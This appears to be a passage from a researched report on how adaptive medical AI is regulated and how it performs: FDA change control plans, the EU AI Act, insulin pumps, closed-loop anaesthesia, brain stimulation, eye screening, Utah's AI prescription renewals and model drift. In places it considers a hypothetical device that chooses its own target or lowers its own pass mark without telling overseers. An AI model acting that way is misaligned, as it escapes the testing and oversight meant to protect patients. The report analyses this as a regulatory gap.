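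The test itself can't be changed in this way. In the ventilator example, the company had planned to retrain the model but then had to use a different reference standard, the method for deciding what the right answer was. The company needed a new submission even though the model's task and patients stayed the same. A system that chose its own measure of success would be making much the same kind of change. The FDA also expects most changes to an authorised plan to need a submission, so a system couldn't lower its own pass mark.

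Under the statute, changes made through a plan must also keep the device within its intended use. This requirement alone wouldn't always prevent a device from adopting a new target. A pump intended to control glucose in people with diabetes would still be doing that if it switched from maximising time in range to avoiding dangerous lows. But the switch could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so it would need a submission unless the plan already listed both aims, with a test for each.

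Like the owner of the frozen planner in the drug factory, a manufacturer might instead claim that picking a new aim doesn't modify the device. The evidence for the original authorisation would then have to cover every aim the pump might pick, so the FDA would still need to know what to test.

### Why do so few devices have a plan?

Predetermined change control plans are still rare. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA databases for AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan. The FDA authorised the first plan in the third quarter of 2023. Eglovitch (2026) reports these results in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

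The study looked for four elements: the FDA's three parts and a plan for notifying users. A list of modifications appeared for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a notification plan for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four appeared for 72%, or about 31 plans. The other elements may be missing only from the public summaries, since the FDA would be unlikely to authorise many plans that lacked a core part. But a hospital that relies on public information may be unable to find out how its device is allowed to change.

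Dabek and colleagues called the low use a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. They found that manufacturers with differing levels of experience could get a plan authorised, and attributed the low numbers to "unidentified barriers". Timing probably explains part of the low use, because the final guidance appeared nearly two years into the study's three-year period and companies often design a device years before they apply.

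Many manufacturers may also gain little from a plan. It covers only changes that would otherwise need a submission, so a company that expects one such change in five years can submit it then. To write a plan, a company must design the tests before it has built the new version, and the FDA's questions about the plan could delay the device. The FDA therefore offers to authorise a device without its plan if problems with the plan remain unresolved. Some companies may have accepted this offer, in which case the 5.4% figure would understate how many had wanted a plan.

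### Does any authorised device learn in use?

It is unclear whether any device on the American market retrains itself in use. In 2019 the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, described two early AI devices as locked, meaning that only the manufacturers could modify their algorithms, according to Zagoudis (2019). One detected eye disease caused by diabetes and the other looked for signs of stroke in brain scans. The published figures on PCCPs don't separate automatic updates from manual ones, so the 43 plans don't settle the question.

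Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, shows how a company has used a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the FDA authorised changes to a locked model. The updated version had to meet the original's statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity, and do no worse than the original in subgroups. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The company replaced one locked model with another as planned, and the device did not learn between versions.

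The answer also depends on what counts as learning. An insulin pump changes one of its parameters during use when it updates its estimate of a patient's needs, although it doesn't retrain a model on thousands of patients. The FDA's category of local changes includes adaptation to individual patients, so this simple adjustment may count as a local change even if nobody markets the pump as AI.

### European device law

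In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies certify most medical devices that carry more than a low risk and assess important changes to them. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has no full equivalent of the American plan. It uses the term "significant changes" mainly for devices still on the market under certificates from before the MDR, which lose their transitional status if their design or intended purpose changes significantly. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the official guidance on significant changes, MDCG 2020-3, applies only to that transition. For other devices, notified bodies and the manufacturer's quality system handle changes.

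In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the EU's medical device rules. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), notified bodies would sort changes into those that need no prior notification, those that need no prior approval, and those that need approval first. Where appropriate, the notified body and manufacturer would agree on a change control plan. RAPS reports that a Commission official said this would make it easier to change software, including AI. Even if the proposal becomes law, the benefit might come slowly, because Baker McKenzie expects notified bodies to need new procedures and definitions first.

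### What the AI Act requires of learning systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for "high-risk" AI. This includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs assessment by a notified body. Three of the Act's provisions directly concern devices that change themselves.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to approve each action, so an insulin pump may dose by itself. But a pump that changed its target without notifying the overseer would be hard to oversee, because a dose that looks wrong for one target may be right for another, and the overseer would need to know the current target to recognize a fault.

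Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which a system's output influences the data it later learns from. Suppose a monitor correctly warns that 100 patients will deteriorate unless treated, and treatment prevents this in 60. If the model retrains on what happened next, it may count those 60 warnings as false alarms and learn to give fewer. Developers of a system that keeps learning must eliminate or reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into it, and must address any remaining loops with suitable countermeasures.

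Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes to a learning system are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory paragraph of the Act, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". If the intended purpose changes, the recital treats the system as a new AI system that needs its own assessment.

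The exemption could therefore cover a model that finds a better way to detect instability, but not one that takes on a different purpose. As in the American case, a target could change within a broadly worded purpose, but the provider would have to show that it had determined that change in advance. Letting the device choose its own aim would hardly qualify, since nobody could assess the result beforehand.

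The exemption also leaves practical questions open. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail an advance description needs, and that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the MDR. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* says it is unclear how the two laws apply together to devices that keep learning. A manufacturer might satisfy the AI Act's exemption and still need its notified body's approval under device law.

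### What changed in 2026

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI don't apply to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, mainly because standards and assessment bodies weren't ready.

The Commission had also proposed taking medical devices out of most of the AI Act and having device law incorporate the Act's requirements instead. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the Council and the Parliament rejected this in an agreement of 7 May 2026. Machinery moved to that arrangement, but medical devices stayed under the Act.

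By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where product law already gives protection equivalent to the AI Act's, so that some of the Act's requirements can be limited. The Commission may limit the articles on human oversight and feedback loops, among others, but not Article 43. Any limit must keep the overall level of protection the same.

If a manufacturer lawfully sells a type of device before August 2028, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change in its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This gives manufacturers a reason to avoid significant design changes to older devices. It is less clear when the rules would apply to a device that keeps learning after August 2028, because its changes may accumulate without any single redesign.

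The amendments also list the types of AI that an assessment body may apply to assess. Systems that learn from their environment have a separate code, and "agentic AI" falls under emerging technologies. A body must be competent in the relevant type, so a manufacturer of a self-directed device might have few assessors to choose from.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) endorsed advance plans in joint principles published with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* says that, under these principles, anticipated changes must be clearly defined and verifiable. The principles also favour plans with narrow limits, evidence throughout the device's life and openness towards users. They are guidance and don't create a legal route by themselves.

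The UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* describes the Commission's proposed revision as broadly closer to current policy in Great Britain. That judgement covers a large package of changes, so it is little guide to how the MHRA would treat a particular plan. The MHRA enforces EU device law in Northern Ireland, so a company selling across the UK may have to satisfy two sets of rules. In 2024 the MHRA launched the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies on AI devices that are hard to fit into existing rules.

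### Changes that nobody foresaw

An advance plan can cover only changes that somebody thought of. Patients might benefit from the monitor's learned ability to predict instability, for example, but they would have to wait while the manufacturer gathers evidence and awaits a decision. The problem grows with the system's capabilities, because a model's changes are hardest to describe in advance when it can find improvements its makers didn't expect.

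Kim (2026) argues more broadly that regulating medical AI as a device is a mistake in both concept and practice, and that the US approach relies on a theory of equivalence that doesn't suit machine learning. Many manufacturers bring devices to the American market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device. If the earlier device has a plan, Congress requires the new product to be compared with the version the FDA authorised, not with later versions made under the plan. This prevents a chain of products from drifting away from anything the FDA has reviewed, but it doesn't answer Kim's objection to using equivalence at all.

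Regulators intend plans to be limited. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes an American plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". An unforeseen change calls for a new submission to the FDA, which intends to concentrate on what has changed most. If a company wants to alter its plan and good test methods already exist, a shorter type of submission may be enough. The agency doubts that it could judge most changes to a device's stated uses before a company makes them.

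That answer is reasonable for the monitor, since a false prediction could lead doctors to treat a stable patient and the existing tests wouldn't show how often this happens. It works less well for a system that finds a new use or aim every week, because each review takes months.

Competence tests like those in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper might suit such a system better, though the paper covers only generative AI. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency would test the complete device as patients or clinicians will use it, not just the underlying model. The discussion paper lists uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use among the risks. It also grades risk on two scales, one running from giving information to acting fully autonomously and the other from limited to severe consequences. Neither scale measures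 who chooses the device's target, so a self-directed insulin pump would be near the top of both, as would a pump that acted alone towards a target its makers had fixed.

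## What has automatic control achieved in treating patients?

In trials, insulin pumps that set their own doses have kept people with diabetes at a healthy glucose level for several more hours a day than ordinary care, and some of these pumps adapt to the patient. But people still choose the glucose level the pump aims for. People also set the targets for machines that control the depth of anaesthesia during surgery, and for brain stimulators that respond to a patient's brain activity. Software that screens eyes or renews prescriptions without a doctor is even more limited, because it makes only one kind of decision.

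### How an insulin pump closes the loop

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the body over years, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, a low glucose level that can lead to confusion, seizures or death within hours. To avoid both, an automated insulin delivery system repeats four steps every few minutes.

A sensor under the skin estimates the glucose level. Software then forecasts where glucose is heading, allowing for insulin that is still working, calculates a dose, and checks that dose against its limits. In simplified form:

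dose = (forecast glucose − set point) ÷ fall in glucose per unit of insulin

Suppose the glucose forecast is 10.0 mmol/L, the set point is 6.7, and one unit lowers this patient's glucose by 2.2. The calculated dose is 1.5 units. If the limit for that period is 1 unit, the pump delivers 1 unit and recalculates at the next reading. A pump that learns might estimate that one unit now lowers glucose by only 1.65, which would raise the calculated dose to 2 units, but the set point would still be 6.7.

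Real systems use more elaborate models. *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* describes CamAPS HX, which runs on an Android phone and sends the pump a new delivery rate every 8 to 12 minutes. It starts from the patient's weight and total daily insulin, then adapts.

*First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* describes the Omnipod system, in which the user and a clinician enter the glucose target and the maximum doses. The system estimates how much background insulin the patient needs and updates that estimate each time the user replaces the disposable pump, or Pod. It limits its doses more strictly while the first Pod is in use, and its estimate usually settles after six to nine days.

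### The bionic pancreas

The iLet bionic pancreas, made by Beta Bionics, leaves less to the user. The user enters their body weight, and from then on the device sets every dose, continually adapting to the user's insulin needs. The user can't change a dose. At meals, they indicate only whether the meal is usual, larger or smaller for that time of day.

The default set point is 120 mg/dL (6.7 mmol/L). The user can change it only slightly, by moving it up or down 10 mg/dL or choosing a different level for part of the day.

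*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) compared the iLet with standard care for 13 weeks at 16 American centres. The researchers randomly assigned 219 people to the iLet and 107 to standard care, in which patients kept their existing way of taking insulin and used a glucose sensor. Participants were aged 6 to 79. The main measure was glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c), which reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. The usual goal is below 7%.

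| Result | Bionic pancreas | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c at the start | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| HbA1c after 13 weeks | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 65% | 54% |
| Median time below 54 mg/dL | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Severe hypoglycaemia, episodes per 100 person-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |

The extra time in range was 2.6 hours a day. The device did not significantly increase the time below 54 mg/dL. Severe hypoglycaemia, in which the patient needs someone else's help, happened 10 times in the iLet group and 3 times in the other group. That difference could easily be chance (P = 0.39), but 13 episodes are too few to rule out a real increase.

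The comparison was fairly demanding, since 30% of the standard-care group already used a partly automated pump. However, patients knew which treatment they had, and the iLet group had far more unscheduled contact with the trial's staff. Two of the trial's designers also worked for Beta Bionics and held shares in it.

The iLet's adaptation had a limit. Two children in the trial needed injections of long-acting insulin because their glucose stayed high even when the iLet gave as much insulin as its algorithm allowed.

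### Newer trials

Researchers have since tested automated insulin delivery in more kinds of patient. In children aged two to five, the Control-IQ system raised time in range by 12.4 percentage points more than standard care, or about three hours a day, according to *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* compared two older MiniMed pumps with injections over six months. Among people who started with an HbA1c above 8%, the pumps lowered it by 0.7 percentage points more than injections. Among the rest, they reduced time below 70 mg/dL by 4.8 percentage points.

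The largest gains are in type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes insulin but responds to it poorly. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found that time in range increased by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. The trials were small, averaging fewer than 80 people each. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* describes a larger trial that aims to follow 244 people for 26 weeks.

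Some systems can run without meal information. In *Fully closed-loop systems*, 16 adolescents at a camp spent three days under each of three conditions, in which the system received exact carbohydrate counts, rough meal sizes or no meal information. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% in all three. This suggests that a controller can manage without meal announcements for a few days, but the study was too small and short to show that they make no difference.

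### What the recalls involve

Several insulin systems have had recalls or safety notices since August 2025, and the faults were in both the hardware and the dosing software. In March 2026, Insulet recalled certain Omnipod 5 Pods because a tear could let insulin leak out. FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* puts this recall in the most serious class. The system may eventually warn the user, but according to the FDA record, the alert responds to persistently high glucose and to automated delivery reaching its maximum, not to the leak itself.

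A leak could also cause a controller that learns to overestimate how much insulin the patient needs, because it would record insulin that never reached the patient while glucose stayed high. Its doses could then be too large once the user fitted a Pod that didn't leak. Limits on dosing and on how fast the controller adapts reduce this risk, but removing it requires some way to tell a leak from a change in the patient.

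Another recall involved a fault in the automation itself. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* reports that some Tandem pumps paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor could give an unexpected automatic correction dose and cause hypoglycaemia. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing* lists 122,958 affected units. The FDA put this recall in Class II, the middle of its three classes. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* describes a separate notice, about Tandem's Mobi pump software, that reached the most serious class in November 2025.

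Beta Bionics began Class II recalls of the iLet's dosing software in August 2025 and of the device in March 2026 (FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump, iLet Dosing Decision Software*, 2026; FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump*, 2026). Medtronic's MiniMed pumps can deliver too much insulin when the user raises them above the point where insulin enters the body, and too little when the user lowers them (AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1743-2026*).

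These notices show that testing the dosing formula isn't enough, because a correct dose can still fail to reach the patient. They give no rate of injury, so we can't tell from them whether automated pumps are more dangerous than manual ones.

### Anaesthesia at a set depth

In closed-loop anaesthesia, the clinician chooses a depth of anaesthesia and the machine adjusts the drug doses to maintain it. Depth is usually measured by the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 calculated from electrical activity picked up at the forehead. Lower numbers mean deeper anaesthesia, and a range of 40 to 60 is generally suitable for surgery.

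*Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* reports a trial with 120 children aged one to six. A machine controlled the anaesthetic propofol in one group, and an anaesthetist controlled it in the other. Both aimed for a bispectral index (BIS) of 50. The machine kept the BIS between 40 and 60 for a larger share of the time, and children in its group spent less time too lightly anaesthetised. The machine also changed the propofol rate more often, which probably explains much of its advantage.

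Machines can also control several drugs at once. *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension* mentions AsisTIVA, a Japanese system that adjusts propofol, the opioid remifentanil and a muscle relaxant.

Automation doesn't always hold patients closer to the set point. In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, a trial during burn surgery, BIS was on target 37% of the time in the automated group and 43% under standard practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both groups, patients were too deeply anaesthetised more than half the time. These figures are a poor test of the automated pain control, because the trial was mainly about remifentanil, which treats pain, while BIS depends mostly on propofol.

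None of these trials tested whether a machine does better by learning about its patient.

### Adaptive brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from electrodes in the brain. Conventional stimulators deliver pulses of constant strength. Adaptive ones measure beta activity, a brain rhythm that tends to be stronger when movement symptoms are worse, and adjust the current in response. In the common two-threshold version, the stimulator raises the current when beta activity rises above an upper threshold and lowers it when the activity falls below a lower one.

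Clinicians choose the signal, the thresholds and the range of current. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* reports that, among eight patients at home, it was sometimes hard to find a useful signal or set the thresholds, and electrical interference could make the stimulator adjust wrongly. On average, the patients reported better well-being on adaptive stimulation, and six of the eight chose to stay on it. They knew which mode they were using, though, so expectation may account for some of the improvement.

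Other results are mixed. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* cites a pooled analysis of 19 small studies in which adaptive stimulation improved movement symptoms by about 34% and used about 55% less energy than constant stimulation. But several of the studies the paper reviews found adaptive and constant stimulation about equally effective.

It also describes ADAPT-PD, the first large trial of a commercial adaptive stimulator in patients' homes. The trial began with 68 people, 30 of whom took part in a randomised comparison between two adaptive modes. According to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, the comparisons with constant stimulation favoured the adaptive modes, but these comparisons were unblinded too. *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Cui, Choi and colleagues, 2026) still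 describes research on long-term home use as limited.

Beta activity is a proxy measure, so a stimulator could keep it within the thresholds while the patient's tremor got worse, and the control loop would not detect the problem. In *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson’s disease*, one of four patients went back to constant stimulation because it suppressed tremor better. The study used months of recordings to predict how beta activity changes, as a step towards stimulators that tune themselves. Such a stimulator would still only choose set points for a signal that people had picked.

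### Rules for closed-loop devices

The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), covers devices that measure something in a patient's body and automatically adjust treatment to control it, including insulin pumps and anaesthesia machines. Parts of it may also apply to implanted brain stimulators, although these raise further questions that the guidance doesn't address.

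The guidance recommends that manufacturers:

- study how patients differ and how one patient's response changes over time
- limit the dose, the total delivered and the rate of change where appropriate
- define when automatic control may start and stop
- record data that would help to explain a failure
- test the device under realistic worst-case conditions

A device also needs a fallback mode, which it enters when a fault stops normal automatic control. If a sensor comes loose, for example, a drug pump might alert the user and continue at a preset rate. The manufacturer should consider how quickly the user can respond and whether they have the information needed to take over, such as how much of the drug the patient has already received.

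When sensor readings stop, the iLet falls back on giving background insulin according to a profile it learned earlier. In the trial, sensor data were available for about 89% of the possible time, so the device operated without them for more than two hours a day. If it had learned the wrong profile, switching to the fallback wouldn't correct the error. A profile set by a clinician would avoid that problem but could become outdated.

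The FDA also warns that good control can hide a patient's decline. Suppose a machine keeps blood pressure normal by giving more and more of a drug to someone who is bleeding internally. The blood pressure alarm stays silent, and staff may notice the bleeding late unless the machine also shows them the rising dose.

The guidance recommends that manufacturers state whether a device will determine therapeutic objectives itself, such as the set point for the variable it controls. It doesn't forbid this or explain how to test it. Its only specific advice on machine learning is to describe the model, its training and its data, and to have an early discussion with the agency.

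IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC 60601-1-10, 2020), part of an international standard, sets requirements for developing such controllers, including adaptive controllers and neural networks as well as simpler designs. The FDA recommends following it, including its clause on fallback modes. In the standard, "command variable" means the controller's instruction, which may be a single value, a range or a function such as a clinical protocol. Manufacturers must provide a way to log the command, the controller's output and the measurements it uses. They must also describe how responses vary between patients and within one patient, and justify any mathematical model they rely on.

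If a self-directed insulin pump raised its glucose set point from 6.7 to 7.5 mmol/L, the log would record the change but not necessarily its purpose. The change could be meant to prevent dangerously low glucose or to reduce alarms, so an investigator would need a separate record of the purpose.

### Screening eyes without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina at the back of the eye and cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. The AI device IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina in ordinary clinics. It either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months, and no doctor has to interpret the images. The manufacturer fixed the level of disease that leads to a referral. IDx-DR is one of the two early AI devices that, in 2019, the FDA's commissioner described as locked.

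*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people at ten American primary care sites. Among the 819 with complete results, the system detected 87.2% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The trial's targets were at least 85% and 82.5%, respectively. In a clinic where 10 of every 100 patients have more than mild retinopathy, those rates would mean about nine correct referrals, eight unnecessary ones and one missed case per 100 patients.

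Field results depend on the clinic as well as the algorithm. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied a different system, made by Google, which rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade in clinics in Thailand. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed an exam within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. Much of the benefit came from having the test available on the spot, which doesn't require software that learns.

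### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. State and federal law don't normally allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only for a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), 192 drugs are eligible, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables. The system passes uncertain cases to a doctor.

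Human review decreases in stages. Healthesystems reports that doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every decision afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review instead gives the threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would mean many more checks.

In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor (TechTarget). Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew, so for every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven that the doctor would not. Some of those renewals might have been harmless, but the rate is high enough to justify checking before the patient gets the drug. Doctronic had earlier told regulators that its system matched doctors 99.2% of the time, though that figure may not measure the same thing.

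The results are also preliminary. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they come from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own doctors, and that the state has started an independent review. The pilot was still in its first phase then, so the published figures describe an AI working under human review. Utah's medical board has objected to the pilot. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the system should need access to patients' health records, which could reveal a problem that a patient forgot to mention.

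### Who chooses, and what the systems learn

None of these five kinds of system chooses its own clinical target:

| System | Who sets the target | What it may adjust | What it learns about the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin delivery | Designers, with a glucose level from the user or clinician | Insulin dose | Insulin needs, in adaptive versions |
| Closed-loop anaesthesia | Clinician | Drug rates | Not tested separately |
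| Adaptive brain stimulation | Clinician | Current, within a range | Usually nothing lasting, since clinicians reset the thresholds |
| Eye screening | Manufacturer | Refer or rescreen | Nothing |
| Prescription renewal | Original prescriber, company and state | Renew or pass to a doctor | No learning reported |

The reinforcement learning programs for sepsis chose treatments more freely, but people set their targets too.

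Only insulin delivery has strong randomised evidence for systems that learn about individual patients. But the trial of the iLet bionic pancreas compared the whole system with standard care, so the benefit may have come from frequent dosing, automatic corrections, adaptation or all three. Learning also has a practical advantage, because the iLet needs only a body weight to start. Without learning, someone would have to enter and revise each patient's insulin settings.

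To measure the value of learning itself, researchers would have to give everyone the same software and let it learn for only half of them. None of the pump trials above made this comparison. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* describes a trial with this design, using an app for people who inject insulin. For 12 weeks, one group kept its prescribed settings while the algorithm updated the other group's settings every week.

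## What is lost when a model is kept fixed?

A locked model can become less accurate because patients, medical practice and equipment change around it. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the loss ranged from too small to measure to an error of more than ten hospital beds a day in a forecast. Regular retraining usually recovered most of the loss. In the most detailed comparison, monthly retraining did about as well as weekly retraining, and the monthly schedule leaves time for people to check each version. None of the gains came from a system choosing its own target.

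### The case for letting models change

Supporters of adaptive AI argue that models are tested under conditions that don't last. Medical practice changes, as it did in 2016 when international guidelines redefined sepsis in terms of organ damage instead of signs of inflammation. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* reports that models trained on the old definition perform erratically against the new one. Instruments change too, including the mass spectrometers that laboratories use to screen for resistant bacteria. In drug factories, raw materials vary and moulds wear down, as on the syringe line that Müller and colleagues studied.

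Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, point out that some AI devices can become more accurate by adapting, and that rules which delay lifesaving devices are themselves a hazard. They would still have manufacturers check adaptive devices by rerunning their original tests, at intervals that grow longer as a device proves stable. This would be cheap, but the newer hospital data they would also allow matter more, because old test data can't show whether a model still suits today's patients.

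Drug companies made a similar case at the EMA's 2023 meeting. Merck KGaA, which had built a model to read the output of chemical analyses, said that unpredictable changes in the data might require frequent retraining. The regulators agreed that change control needs to become more agile.

### How fast do locked models decay?

Researchers usually measure drift in a model's discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. Its common measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well the predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk, about 10 of them should have the outcome.

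In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four locked systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The calibration slope in the table should be 1. A lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, so they overestimate high risks and underestimate low ones.

| System | AUROC before use | AUROC after month six | Slope before use | Slope after month six |
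|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis risk | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration worsened before the AUROC did, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have noticed the decline late. The decline was associated much more with missing and delayed input data than with changes in the patients, which makes retraining a doubtful remedy. If nurses start recording a vital sign later than before, retraining adapts the model to predict without it, whereas fixing the recording restores the information.

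*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found less drift than its headline figure suggests. It examined a score that predicts hospital admission or death within 90 days for more than 5 million US veterans a year. The study found no significant drift in scores from 2016 to 2018, but by 2020 the share of flagged patients who were later admitted or died had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms.

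But the threshold studied always flags the 10% of patients with the highest scores, and during the pandemic the outcome fell from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%. Even if the model had kept finding the same 48% of cases, the share of flagged patients who had the outcome would have dropped to 0.48 × 3.0 ÷ 10, or about 14.4%. So the score was hardly worse at finding cases, although its predictions became less accurate for the patients at highest risk.

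Some locked models perform about as well as updated ones. Yuan, Luk and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections*, trained models on Oxfordshire patients from 2017 to 2021. On patients from 2023, the original models did about as well as versions retrained from scratch or updated with the 2022 data. However, the test covered only one year, and the models had less accuracy to lose because they were only modestly accurate to begin with (AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 in 2022).

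Newer data aren't always better. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong tested models on patients from 2018. A model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for one trained on 2017 data, but the model trained on 2013 data did best (0.881).

It is also hard to predict which changes will cause problems for a model. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied seven Toronto hospitals. Two of them switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, and this caused no detectable shift in the data. At another hospital, a change in the number of two other blood tests did cause a shift, and the model became less accurate for some groups of patients.

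Often only the overall level of risk changes. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery, and *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports how it performed over 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of Polish intensive care units, calls this kind of error "level drift". Re-estimating the baseline risk corrects it without a new model.

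A widely quoted study by Vela and colleagues found that performance declined in 91% of 128 combinations of models and data sets. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that these combinations came from several fields, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many medical tools will decay.

### Does updating help?

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of retraining schedules. Their model predicts which children arriving at a hospital in Perth, Australia, will need a bed. Using five years of past records, they compared nine retraining schedules with a version of the model that never changed.

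| Retraining | Average AUROC | Average daily error, in beds |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.7 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.7 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.9 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

The locked version's error reached 10.6 beds a day in 2024, at a hospital that admits about 38 children a day from its emergency department. The difference between weekly and monthly retraining was small enough to be due to chance. A hospital could therefore spend a few weeks checking each version and lose little of the benefit, but it would lose much of it by waiting a year for approval. The study measured bed planning, so it doesn't show that patients were harmed.

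*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared a locked model with two retrained ones over six years at a second Perth hospital. The locked model was wrong by 7.4 beds a day on average, and the retrained ones by 4.0 to 4.5. Retraining every three months was no better than retraining every six months, and the error grew over time even with retraining.

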